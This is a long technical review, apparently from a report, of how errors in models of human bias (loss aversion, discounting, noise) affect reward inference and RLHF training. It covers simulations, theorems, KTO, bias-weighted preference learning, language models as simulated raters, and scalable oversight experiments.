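Any λ or b that a developer borrows will be somewhat wrong for a new team of overseers, so it matters how much such errors affect the inferred reward function. Experiments with people can hardly settle this question, because nobody knows a person's true reward function to compare with the inferred one. Most researchers have therefore chosen a reward function and a bias, simulated the resulting behaviour, and tested how well a program recovers the reward function when it assumes the right bias, a wrong one or none. Others have tried to prove how large the errors can get.

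### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes an early program that infers preferences and biases together. The program allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value and k sets the strength of the bias. Like a present-bias factor b below 1, hyperbolic discounting leads people to make plans they later abandon.

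Some people foresee that they will be tempted and others don't. In the paper's example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, not expecting the doughnut shop on the way to tempt her, and ends up eating doughnuts. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The program initially assigns equal probability to many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and random noise, then updates these probabilities based on the routes the person took. In one test, the person went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once, and the program calculated a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the café visit to noise.

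Evans and colleagues assumed only the form of the bias and let k vary instead of using a published value. That was enough to reverse the conclusion. But 59% is not much above 50%, and false beliefs make the problem harder. If a noodle shop in the area is closed, Beth may have taken the longer route because she wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed, or because she was avoiding temptation. We can't tell which from her route alone.

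Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people two earlier trips to the café and then asked them to rate explanations of the two routes. Participants gave their highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. People therefore readily make the normative assumption that the program needs, but their agreement does not prove that Alice values the café more.

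### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the bias from data without being told its form. Their simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. The score was the percentage of the maximum reward that an optimal planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

Behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors, so the program needed assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and tried two further assumptions separately. In one method, they gave the program the person's rewards in 7,000 tasks. It learned from these how the person plans, then used this to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other method, they gave it no rewards but assumed that people plan nearly optimally. The program first learned to imitate simulated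 optimal planners, then adjusted its model of the person and its estimate of the rewards together. Without the imitation step, it scored about 3%, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

Both methods used a neural network that imitates planning, and they scored 89.5% and 86.4% on average over 12 kinds of simulated people. The same network scored 79.7% when it assumed Boltzmann noise and 67.0% when it assumed optimal choices, so learning the bias helped. But the network was a poor planner, and the table compares it with an exact planner that assumed the person was rational.

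| Simulated person | Exact planner, assumes a rational person | Network, assumes Boltzmann noise | Network, learns the bias from known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 98.1% | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Hyperbolic, does not foresee temptation | 96.1% | 74.4% | 91.1% |
| Short-sighted | 87.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Overconfident | 97.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% |
| Noise only | 8.7% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Hyperbolic with noise | 47.7% | 77.3% | 98.5% |
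| Overconfident with noise | 8.7% | 84.1% | 79.2% |

For people who made no random errors, the exact planner did better than the learned model whatever their bias, even though it assumed that they had none. Shah and colleagues suggest that such results occur because a biased person may still reach the best square in the end, and a program can then find that square by assuming the person is rational. When people did make random errors, the learned model did better. Ignoring this noise reduced performance far more than ignoring any of the biases, which is another reason for a developer to measure raters' noise before worrying about the exact value of λ.

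Shah and colleagues expected better networks to reduce the loss from approximate planning. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks may be harder to defend. People's estimated attitudes to risk change from one task to another, and Shah and colleagues themselves call the assumption strong. Their first method, however, resembles measuring real overseers' errors on questions with known answers, which a developer can do.

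### Biases as changes to the Bellman update

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many biases within one framework. Their starting point was the Bellman update, a standard calculation for planning several steps ahead. A state is a situation, such as having a piece of unchecked code, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. The calculation starts with every V at zero and repeatedly replaces it with

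new V(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + δV(s′)].

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P is the probability of each, r is the immediate reward, and δ is the discount factor. Each repetition extends the calculation one step further ahead.

For example, a reviewer can spend 5 minutes checking some code or approve it unchecked, with a 10% chance of a fault that takes 100 minutes to repair in the next step. With δ = 1, approving looks better in the first round because it takes no time, while checking takes 5 minutes. In the second round, the state with the fault has a value of −100, so approving leads to 10 minutes of repairs on average and checking is better. A reviewer who plans only one step ahead therefore approves the code. A program that assumes full planning would infer from the approval that a repair takes less than 50 minutes. If it instead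 assumed, correctly, that the reviewer plans only one step ahead, it would infer nothing about repairs.

Chan and colleagues produced eight types of bias by changing one part of the update at a time:

| Part of the update | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| Choice of the maximum | Boltzmann noise |
| Probabilities P | Illusion of control; optimism or pessimism |
| Reward r | Loss aversion, with reduced sensitivity to large amounts |
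| Sum of present and future reward | Attention to the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting; a low δ; planning only a few steps ahead |

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. A program observed up to 30 actions and calculated the probability of each reward function. The researchers scored the program by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the true function. A program that gives all 64 functions the same probability scores 4.16. One that gives the true function a probability of one half scores 0.69, and one that gives it a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9. Log loss therefore heavily penalises a program that is confident and wrong.

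When the program assumed Boltzmann noise but the simulated person had another bias, its log loss could be worse than with no inference. The cause was the wrong model, not a lack of information in biased behaviour. With the right model, every type of bias except loss aversion had some strength at which simulated people revealed more about their rewards than rational ones did.

In one driving simulation, a program had to infer which of four possible reward functions a driver had. With no information, its log loss would be 1.386. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their rewards, so observing them lowered the log loss only to 1.383. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently if they cared a lot about speed, and observing them lowered the log loss to 0.690. A program can thus use an error in a person's planning to infer what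 the person wants, but only if its model of the person accounts for the error.

In many cases, a program that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise, which is the most useful finding for a developer with a borrowed parameter. Even a program that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low δ and a limited number of planning steps, did better than one that assumed neither. But all the people in these tests were simulated, each had only the bias the experimenters chose, and most of the environments were tiny.

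### When a wrong λ is better than none

"In many cases" doesn't specify how wrong a parameter can be before it does harm. We can work this out for a single comparison like the one about booking software. If an AI corrects with an assumed λ, its estimate of w, the true weight of an hour lost, is wrong by a factor of the rater's λ divided by the assumed λ. If it makes no correction, the estimate is wrong by a factor of the rater's λ.

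In proportional terms, the correction reduces the error only if the true λ is greater than the square root of the assumed λ. An AI that assumes a λ of 2.25 therefore does better than one that ignores loss aversion if the rater's λ is above 1.5. For a rater with a λ of 1.31, the correction makes the estimate worse, changing the AI's w from 31% too high to 42% too low.

For an assumed λ of 1.955, the correction makes the estimate worse for groups whose average λ is below 1.40. If the averages of new groups vary as much as the averages of published papers do, about 23% of groups would fall below this threshold. The share that would be made worse is about 30% for an assumed λ of 2.25 and 10% for 1.31. A smaller correction removes less of the error in a group with strong loss aversion, but it is less likely to make the estimate worse. Individual raters vary more than group averages do, so a correction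 that improves the estimate for most groups will still make it worse for many of their members.

### Whether small errors stay small

In a task with many steps, the relation between an error in the human model and an error in the inferred reward is less simple. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a general limit. They measure the error in a human model by its divergence from the person's true behaviour. For a choice between two options, if the person picks the first with probability p and the model predicts q, the divergence is

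p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero when the model is right. The rater with a λ of 2.25 and a β of 0.1 picks the new booking software 15% of the time. The plain Boltzmann model predicts 88%, which gives a divergence of 1.41. A model with a λ of 1.955 predicts 30%, and the divergence falls to 0.06.

Hong and colleagues first prove that, in tasks with continuous actions, a human model can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still produce a very large error in the inferred reward. In an example like theirs, a person sets a slider between 0 and 1, and a reward parameter θ determines which end is better. From a setting of 0.9, a Boltzmann program infers that θ is close to 1. But a person with a θ close to 0 could behave just as the model predicts, except for an extreme liking for a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, this person hardly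 differs from the model overall, yet their most likely setting is 0.9, which leads the program to the wrong θ. The proof requires the unusual preference to fall exactly at the setting used for the inference, and Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely.

They therefore add a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for an option rises, a choice that has become less likely must not become more likely again. More exactly, the logarithm of each choice's probability must curve downwards as the reward parameters change, by at least a constant c. Under this condition,

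expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

If the condition holds, halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error, so a better human model gives a tighter guarantee. The guarantee's usefulness also depends on c. In a Boltzmann choice between two options, with reward differences measured in units of 1/β, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing a given option. If p always lies between 10% and 90%, c is 0.09 and the multiplier 2/c is about 22. If p can reach 99%, c is about 0.01 and the multiplier is about 200. The guarantee is weakest for the most consistent raters because their nearly certain choices reveal little about how much better the preferred option is.

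Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor:

2 × number of actions × largest reward × error in δ / [(1 − assumed δ) × (1 − true δ)].

With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the limit is 200, which is far too high to be reassuring. The error in δ is only 0.01, but someone with a δ of 0.99 cares about rewards a hundred steps away, and the error builds up over those steps.

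Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than these limits. In three small grid environments and the game Lunar Lander, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the simulated bias became stronger. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. They trained a network to imitate these players, then moved the assumed human model step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The program's estimate of the pad's location improved as the assumed model got closer to the imitation.

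The improvement came from data on the same players in the same game, and the researchers knew the players' goal. A developer who takes a parameter from a psychology study has neither advantage. The program also had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, so there were few ways for the inference to go wrong.

### An error of 0.01 in the discount factor

Hong and colleagues measure the error in an inferred reward function as the squared distance between its parameters and the true ones. Skalse and Abate object to this measure. Multiplying every reward by ten produces a large distance but doesn't change which policy is best. If all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs produces a small distance but makes the best policy the worst. Skalse and Abate also criticise strong log-concavity as an opaque condition, and Hong and colleagues themselves describe a simple navigation task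 that violates it.

Skalse and Abate use an alternative distance that doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards or on any other difference that can't affect the ranking of policies. It is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies identically, 1 if the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 if the reward functions are unrelated. They prove that if a program assumes the wrong discount factor, this distance between the true and the inferred reward functions can be 0.5 or more, however small the error.

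They explain the reason with an environment of three states, in which a person can go straight from the start to the end or stop at a middle state on the way. Let the middle state be a check that a reviewer can run before approving some code, and suppose that two reviewers both have a δ of 0.91 per step:

- The first reviewer gets a benefit worth 1 minute from running the check, and nothing later.
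- The second loses 181 minutes to the check but saves 200 minutes in the next step.

The check is worth 0.91 × 200 − 181 = 1 minute to both reviewers, so they behave identically, and a program that assumes a δ of 0.90 cannot distinguish them. But at 0.90, the second reviewer's check is worth 0.90 × 200 − 181 = −1 minute, while the first reviewer's is still worth running. Whatever the program infers from their shared behaviour, it will be wrong about at least one of them when it ranks policies with its own discount factor.

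The same happens if the program is wrong about what people expect to follow from their actions. Say two reviewers both believe that 1% of outputs contain a serious error. One gains 1 minute from approving a good output unread and loses nothing from approving a bad one. The other gains 2 minutes from a good one and loses 99 from a bad one. Each expects to gain an average of 0.99 minutes by approving an output unread. A program that uses an error rate of 2% would calculate an average gain of 0.98 minutes for the first reviewer and −0.02 for the second, although they behave the same way. This is a serious problem for AI oversight, because reviewers often learn error rates from small and unrepresentative samples.

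A wrong β, by contrast, doesn't change the ranking of policies if it is wrong by the same factor everywhere. If a rater's β is 0.1 and the program assumes 0.05, every inferred reward is twice its true size, so the policies stay in the same order. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a related model of noisy choice, provided that the rescaled rewards stay within the range the program allows. The result doesn't cover a team in which some raters guess, or a β that varies by comparison, as in the proposal from Horter and colleagues. The scale also matters if the developer adds the inferred reward to another quantity, such as a penalty for computing time.

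### How much weight the worst cases deserve

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis considers the worst case. By their definition, a human model fails if a single pair of reward functions leads to a large error, even if inference works well for most others. Their discounting theorem also allows any reward function. In the example of the two reviewers, the error of 0.01 changes the value of the check by 0.01 times the later saving, so it can reverse a net value of 1 minute only if that saving exceeds 100 minutes. A developer who knows that no check saves more than an hour can rule out the problem in this case. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the true reward function must remain among those allowed.

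This explains most of the apparent conflict with the earlier simulations. Chan and colleagues allowed 64 reward functions, and the program in the Lunar Lander experiment had to infer only one number. With so few possibilities, there may be no other reward function that produces the same behaviour but ranks policies differently. The neural networks that score AI answers can represent a much wider range of rewards, so a developer cannot assume they will tolerate errors as well as those small programs did.

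However, the theorem about discounting applies only when rewards can move between steps in a sequence. When a rater compares two finished answers, they make a single choice, and an error in λ causes only a proportional error in w. The theorem matters more for overseers who direct an AI agent through a long task, or whose own work the AI observes over many steps. It concerns the constant factor δ, so we cannot directly infer from it how much harm a wrong value of b would do.

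Hyperbolic discounting causes a further difficulty even if the human model is exactly right. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1 now, exercising has a reward of −16 in the next step, and the benefit has a reward of 30 in the step after that. With the discount parameter k set to 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. Once it is time to exercise, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home instead.

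If the benefit were 26 or 10 instead of 30, the hyperbolic discounter would never join, so an observer couldn't tell those two cases apart from the person's behaviour. Without discounting, joining and exercising would be worth 9 in the first case and −7 in the second, so the choice of a person who didn't discount would distinguish them. Skalse and Abate conclude that the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically generally contains too little information to identify the best policy. A developer who knew an overseer's k perfectly would still need other evidence, such as what the overseer says about the value of exercise.

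### Foresight, attention and learning in recent work

Since 2025, researchers have added more realistic limits on human planning and tested some of them on real people. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers from people's behaviour how their attention is biased. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built into reward inference a limited foresight that varies with the situation. They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway.

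| Measure | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Actions predicted, standard model | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Actions predicted, limited foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Actions predicted, imitation without rewards | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| Correlation between the rewards from the standard and limited-foresight models | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Correlation between the rewards from two runs of the limited-foresight model | 0.80 | 0.87 |

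The better human model predicted people's actions considerably more accurately, but switching to it changed the inferred rewards barely more than rerunning the same program did. We don't know which rewards were closer to the truth, because the data came from real people, whose true rewards are unknown. We can't judge this from the predictions either, because the program that predicted best only imitated people and inferred no rewards.

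The results also give a reason not to use a foresight parameter from one task in another. Near a vehicle, weight shifted toward short foresight in the road-crossing model but toward long foresight in the highway model, even though the two traffic tasks look quite similar. However, the highway result varied a lot between training runs, so this contrast needs confirmation.

Two other papers extend the theory. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) covers programs that learn from comparisons but misjudge the situation in which the events took place. It derives a limit on the resulting error in the reward, which, unlike the error from having too few comparisons, does not shrink as more are collected. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling human error assume a person's behaviour follows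 a fixed policy, and studies reward inference from someone who is still learning. New raters are still learning, so even a parameter measured on the right people and the right task may describe only their first weeks.

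## Bias models in the training of language models

Developers who train language models seldom include a λ or a b in their formulas. The best-known attempt to use bias research is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method from 2024 that takes its name and general shape from prospect theory. A method from 2026 keeps the Boltzmann model but gives every comparison its own β. Neither method's designers relied on numbers that psychologists had estimated. Other researchers have used published numbers to make language models behave like biased people, which raises the question of whether such models could stand in for overseers.

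### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

The main alternative when KTO appeared was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which a rater preferred. KTO needs only a verdict on each answer, such as a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, compare the model in training with a frozen copy from before this training. For each answer, r is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become. If training has doubled its probability, r is 0.69. The value of the answer is then

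λ_D × logistic(κ(r − z₀)) if the rater approved it

λ_U × logistic(κ(z₀ − r)) if the rater rejected it.

The loss for each answer is its weight, λ_D or λ_U, minus this value. Minimising the average loss makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The reference point z₀ is the average r of the answers that the model would currently give, and κ sets how quickly value levels off. (The paper writes κ as β, a letter kept here for the Boltzmann model.)

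| Part of the theory | Prospect theory (1992) | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Money gained or lost | Change in the log-probability of an answer |
| Reference point | Usually what the person has now | Average change over the model's own answers |
| Curvature | Exponent of 0.88 | Logistic curve |
| Loss aversion | λ of 2.25 | Two weights, λ_D and λ_U, both 1 by default |
| Decision weights | γ of 0.61 for gains | None |

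Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the exponent because it made training numerically unstable. They left out decision weights because people never see the full range of answers a model could give.

The default weights of 1 mean no loss aversion. The recommended settings, found by trial and error, count approved answers between 1 and 1.5 times as much as rejected ones after adjusting for unequal numbers of each, which is the reverse of loss aversion. The table shows one model's scores on school mathematics and a set of hard reasoning tasks as λ_D varied and λ_U stayed at 1.

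| λ_D | Weight of a rejected answer relative to an approved one | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 0.75 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 0.50 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The setting closest to the published λ, in the first row, had by far the worst reasoning score. Because the tests check for right answers, this result is not evidence about how loss averse raters are. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that producing good answers matters more on such tests than avoiding bad ones, and that a heavier weight on rejected answers may suit tasks like preventing toxic output. The best weights therefore depend on what the developer wants from the model, not on the raters' psychology.

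λ also has a different purpose in this formula than in a human model. An AI that infers what a rater values divides by λ to remove the bias, whereas KTO maximises value as prospect theory says people feel it, so a higher λ_U would build loss aversion into the model. Suppose a share q of raters approve of an answer. Under the formula, training raises the answer's probability only if q × λ_D is greater than (1 − q) × λ_U. The answer therefore needs approval from more than half the raters if the weights are equal, and from more than 69% if λ_U is 2.25 and λ_D is 1. With those unequal weights, if 60% of raters approved of replacing the booking software, the model would learn to recommend it less often.

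The shape taken from prospect theory seemed to help. Removing the reference point lowered the score on each test by about four points. A curve that was concave for losses as well as gains lowered the mathematics score by 11.0 points and the reasoning score by 9.4, and with a straight line the reasoning score fell to 6.1. But Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the logistic curve has another advantage. It is almost flat far from the reference point, so answers whose label strongly contradicts what the model has learned have little effect on training, and many of these answers are mislabelled. This would help with noisy data even if nobody felt gains and losses in this way. They also think people almost certainly judge text differently from gambles.

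When KTO first appeared, people preferred the KTO-trained model's answer to a reference answer in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, against 62.1% of 214 for DPO. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, now lists KTO as one of several methods that give developers more choices without making RLHF obsolete. In *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), KTO did worse than the paper's own method, even though KTO had an additional setting to tune. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared five methods, including KTO, by training models on one subject and testing them on another. How they adapted the model to the new subject often mattered more than which method they used.

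Recent users of KTO have little interest in the psychology behind it. *ToolRec* (2026), which suggests queries to users of an on-device assistant, uses KTO because KTO does not need paired answers, and its version of the formula has no λ_D or λ_U. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) treats these two weights as ordinary settings for developers to search over.

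In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), two of whom helped design KTO, add the decision weights that KTO left out. They assume that these weights have the same shape for a model's outputs as for money, since nobody can measure how people perceive the probabilities of so many possible outputs. Models trained on their own fresh answers had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as those of models trained on a fixed set of old answers, and the new method closed this gap when the old answers were suitable.

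The assumption about shape is doubtful because users see a model's outputs one at a time. People who learn about risks this way often choose as if rare events hardly mattered, while the formula in *Humanline* overweights extreme outcomes. The method also reduced the resources needed for training on mathematics problems that a program can check. Those checks don't involve human perception, so at least some of the benefit must have another cause.

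### A separate β for each comparison

Horter and colleagues make no assumption about the size of any bias. They ask a language model to estimate the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

β = logistic(k(θ − D)).

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. The values used for the larger dataset were a θ of 0.40 and a k of 30, so β is 0.95 for a choice with a D of 0.3 and 0.05 for one with a D of 0.5. This curve is so steep that β acts almost like a switch that keeps or drops each comparison.

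Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, including anchoring and sunk costs. Its designers wrote the questions with the help of a psychologist and a medical data expert. CogBias, which was designed for testing language models, has about 30,000 cases covering 30 biases. Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping, which they regard as a social bias. They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one. For BRU, a language model picked the option that best fitted the bias. For CogBias, they used the dataset's own measure of bias.

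Horter and colleagues constructed the ratings of these answers instead of collecting them from people. They included each question four times, three times with the biased answer marked as preferred and once with the correct one. With a fixed β, the three biased labels outweigh the correct one. With the β values above, three biased labels with a D of 0.5 have a combined pull of 0.14 at the start of training, compared with 0.95 for one correct label with a D of 0.3.

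ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking was the judge that estimated D for BRU, and it gave the biased answer the higher score in 98% of pairs. The judge for CogBias was a much smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored each pair in both orders. This judge tended to pick the wrong answer for some biases, so Horter and colleagues checked it on 20 annotated examples per bias and reversed its scores where necessary, which raised its accuracy to 82%. They trained a reward model with the resulting β values, used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model, and measured how often that model gave the correct answer.

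| Training on three biased labels for each correct one | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.4% | 40.9% |
| β fixed at 1 | 1.8% | 9.9% |
| β set for each comparison | 67.6% | 49.2% |

When three quarters of the labels were biased, training with a fixed β produced a model that was wrong almost every time on CogBias. The reward model learns which answer the labels usually favor, and further training pushes the language model to give that answer whenever it can. Other fixed values of β did no better, which fits the theoretical result that if β is wrong by the same factor everywhere, the error only rescales the rewards.

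Setting β for each comparison prevented this collapse. The absolute scores are less impressive, because guessing between two answers would be right about half the time. The BRU score of 49.2% is no better than guessing, and its improvement over the original model was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions. On CogBias, accuracy was 82.7% with equal numbers of biased and correct labels and 53.5% with five biased labels for each correct one. The method reduces the influence of biased labels, but because β cannot fall below zero, it never turns a biased label into evidence for the other answer. It therefore still needs a source of correct labels.

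Results also depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases in CogBias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the final model's score was over 80 points higher than with a fixed β. For the four biases where the judge's accuracy was close to chance, the gain was at most one point. When Horter and colleagues added noise until the judge was right only 57% of the time, the β values still did more good than harm. But they compared only the β values themselves and did not retrain the language model with the noisier scores.

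It also mattered that D concerned the chosen answer. When β depended only on whether the question invited a bias, accuracy on BRU stayed at 9.4%. A rater who avoids the error in the Linda problem provides a particularly useful label, but a β that depends only on the question would discount that label along with the wrong ones.

The experiment does not include a comparison with labels chosen by the judge alone. A judge that identifies the biased answer in 98% of BRU's pairs could have labelled the data by itself, so we can't tell whether the simulated human labels added anything. Horter and colleagues argue that a model may recognise a bias more easily than it avoids one. That would be a good reason to use a judge, but it does not show that the judge should only adjust weights instead of choosing the labels.

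Real ratings would be harder to judge, because most pairs of AI answers do not consist of one correct answer and one textbook error, and the judge would have to separate bias from good reasons that it has no information about. If a rater rejects the new booking software because the firm could lose 60 hours, a judge that checks for loss aversion might give this choice a high D, although the firm may have no hours to spare. Dropping every such comparison would remove legitimate caution from the training data along with the bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but defend the method, arguing that it applies only where psychologists have long documented errors.

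Horter and colleagues chose k and θ using validation questions with known answers, and expect that these settings may change with the dataset and the annotators, so they are not psychological constants either. A developer with a new team of raters would therefore need some questions with known answers to choose the settings and check the judge's accuracy. The method avoids the problem of transferring λ but raises the same problem for k, θ and the judge's accuracy.

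### What raters believe about the AI

Data from people show another reason why a judge could misread a rater's choice. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether raters' choices depend on how capable they think the AI is. For example, a self-driving car might take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver but worse for a clumsy one, so a rater's preference between two recordings of the car may depend on how well the rater expects it to drive after training.

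Participants compared 15 pairs of simulated driving videos. Both videos in a pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and left less room for mistakes. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Of 259 people, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group. Those who had seen the crashes chose the cautious driving more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we compared a random person from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crashes would lean further towards caution about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. Dandekar and colleagues also counted only answers given with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary ratings could be different.

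This influence on ratings is not necessarily a bias, since preferring the cautious route is sensible if the car really is clumsy. In a simulation where a car-like agent moved at random half the time, training on the choices of raters who knew this gave better results than training on the choices of raters who expected perfect driving. But when only 10% of moves were random, training on the choices of raters who expected perfect driving gave better results than training on the choices of raters with accurate beliefs.

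The same rating can mean different things depending on what the rater has seen the AI do. A λ estimated from gambles contains no information about this, and neither does a judge's D if the judge sees only the question and the two answers. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative examples of the AI's current behaviour before they rate it, but warn that a developer could manipulate the ratings by choosing which examples to show.

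### Language models as stand-ins for overseers

Human raters are expensive, so a developer may want to test a training method on language models that imitate them. The test can predict results with real raters only if the imitations have realistic biases. In *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) tried to produce such biases by prompting four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to act as different types of investors. These included a "rational" investor, who goes by expected values, and a "loss-averse" one, who finds losses particularly painful. They then estimated the models' bias parameters and compared them with values from the literature, including a λ of 2.25.

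| Parameter | Rational profile | Highest value from a biased profile | Human benchmark | Difference between highest value and benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion (λ) | 1.12 | 3.00 | 2.25 | +33% |
| Following the crowd | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.70 | +29% |
| Expecting trends to continue | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.60 | +47% |
| Anchoring | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.43 | +56% |
| Selling winners and keeping losers | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.60 | −87% |

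The prompts changed every parameter in the table in the expected direction, but they controlled the size of the change poorly. Yee and Koh rate the first four results as "strong", which they define as within 20% of the human benchmark, yet all four overshoot it by more than that. The rating is easier to defend if it means that the benchmark lies between the results for the two profiles, so that a milder prompt might reach it. But that isn't true of anchoring, where the models were above the benchmark under both profiles.

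Yee and Koh also conclude that language models without a biased profile are more rational than people. For loss aversion, that conclusion depends on which published estimate for people is right. The rational profile's λ of 1.12 is about half the benchmark of 2.25, but it is within 15% of the 1.31 from one meta-analysis and within 5% of the 1.07 from another. If the lowest estimate is correct, the rational profile already matches people, and the loss-averse profile makes the models imitate people much less accurately.

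Yechiam and Tarabeih tested how such disagreements in the literature affect language models. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 the abstract of one of three meta-analyses of loss aversion, whose average λ values were 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07, and asked the models to accept or reject coin tosses that would win $6 or lose between $2 and $10. They ran 100 separate sessions per model in each condition. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after the abstract with the highest average and 1.04 after the one with the lowest. Qwen's values were 1.17 and 1.05, a much smaller difference in the same direction. With no abstract, GPT-4o's λ was 1.09. With the full papers instead of the abstracts, it ranged from 1.08 to 1.52.

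The instructions explain part of this. Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that behaves like the people in the abstract may just be following that instruction. But they had left it out of an earlier experiment, and the models still shifted towards the behaviour described. That experiment described a fictitious study in which people were either loss averse or the opposite. Qwen's λ was 1.74 after the description of loss-averse people and about 0.93 after the description of the opposite. The size of the fictitious study, 10,583 participants or 43, made almost no difference, although a careful reader would trust the small study much less.

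Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may copy less. GPT-4o also copied less when it decided on all the coin tosses together instead of one at a time. The description then affected its choices only when the gain and loss were equal.

A simulated overseer can still be useful when the developer chooses the bias, as in the simulations of reward learning. But the developer first has to measure λ in the simulated raters, since prompting them to be loss averse may produce a λ of 3.00 when the developer wants 2.25.

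A developer cannot use simulated overseers to find out which λ real overseers have. If the simulated overseers' λ comes from a paper in the prompt, recovering it from their choices adds no evidence beyond what the paper contained. Suppose a developer used GPT-4o's answers to estimate λ for the rater who was indifferent about the booking software. The AI would risk up to 107 hours for an even chance of saving 100 if the prompt contained the first abstract, but at most 63 if it contained the last, even though the rater was the same.

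## How people judge AI answers in oversight experiments

A developer needs data from people who judge real AI answers, because language models that imitate raters cannot show how real raters err. Most such data come from research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can check AI systems that have more knowledge than they do. In these experiments, the researchers know which answers are right but the participants don't, so we can count the participants' errors without first assuming what they value.

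### Checking an AI that is usually right

In an encouraging early experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult multiple-choice questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025). On factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That would raise the joint score without anyone finding a flaw in the model's reasoning. But people may also have talked longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern.

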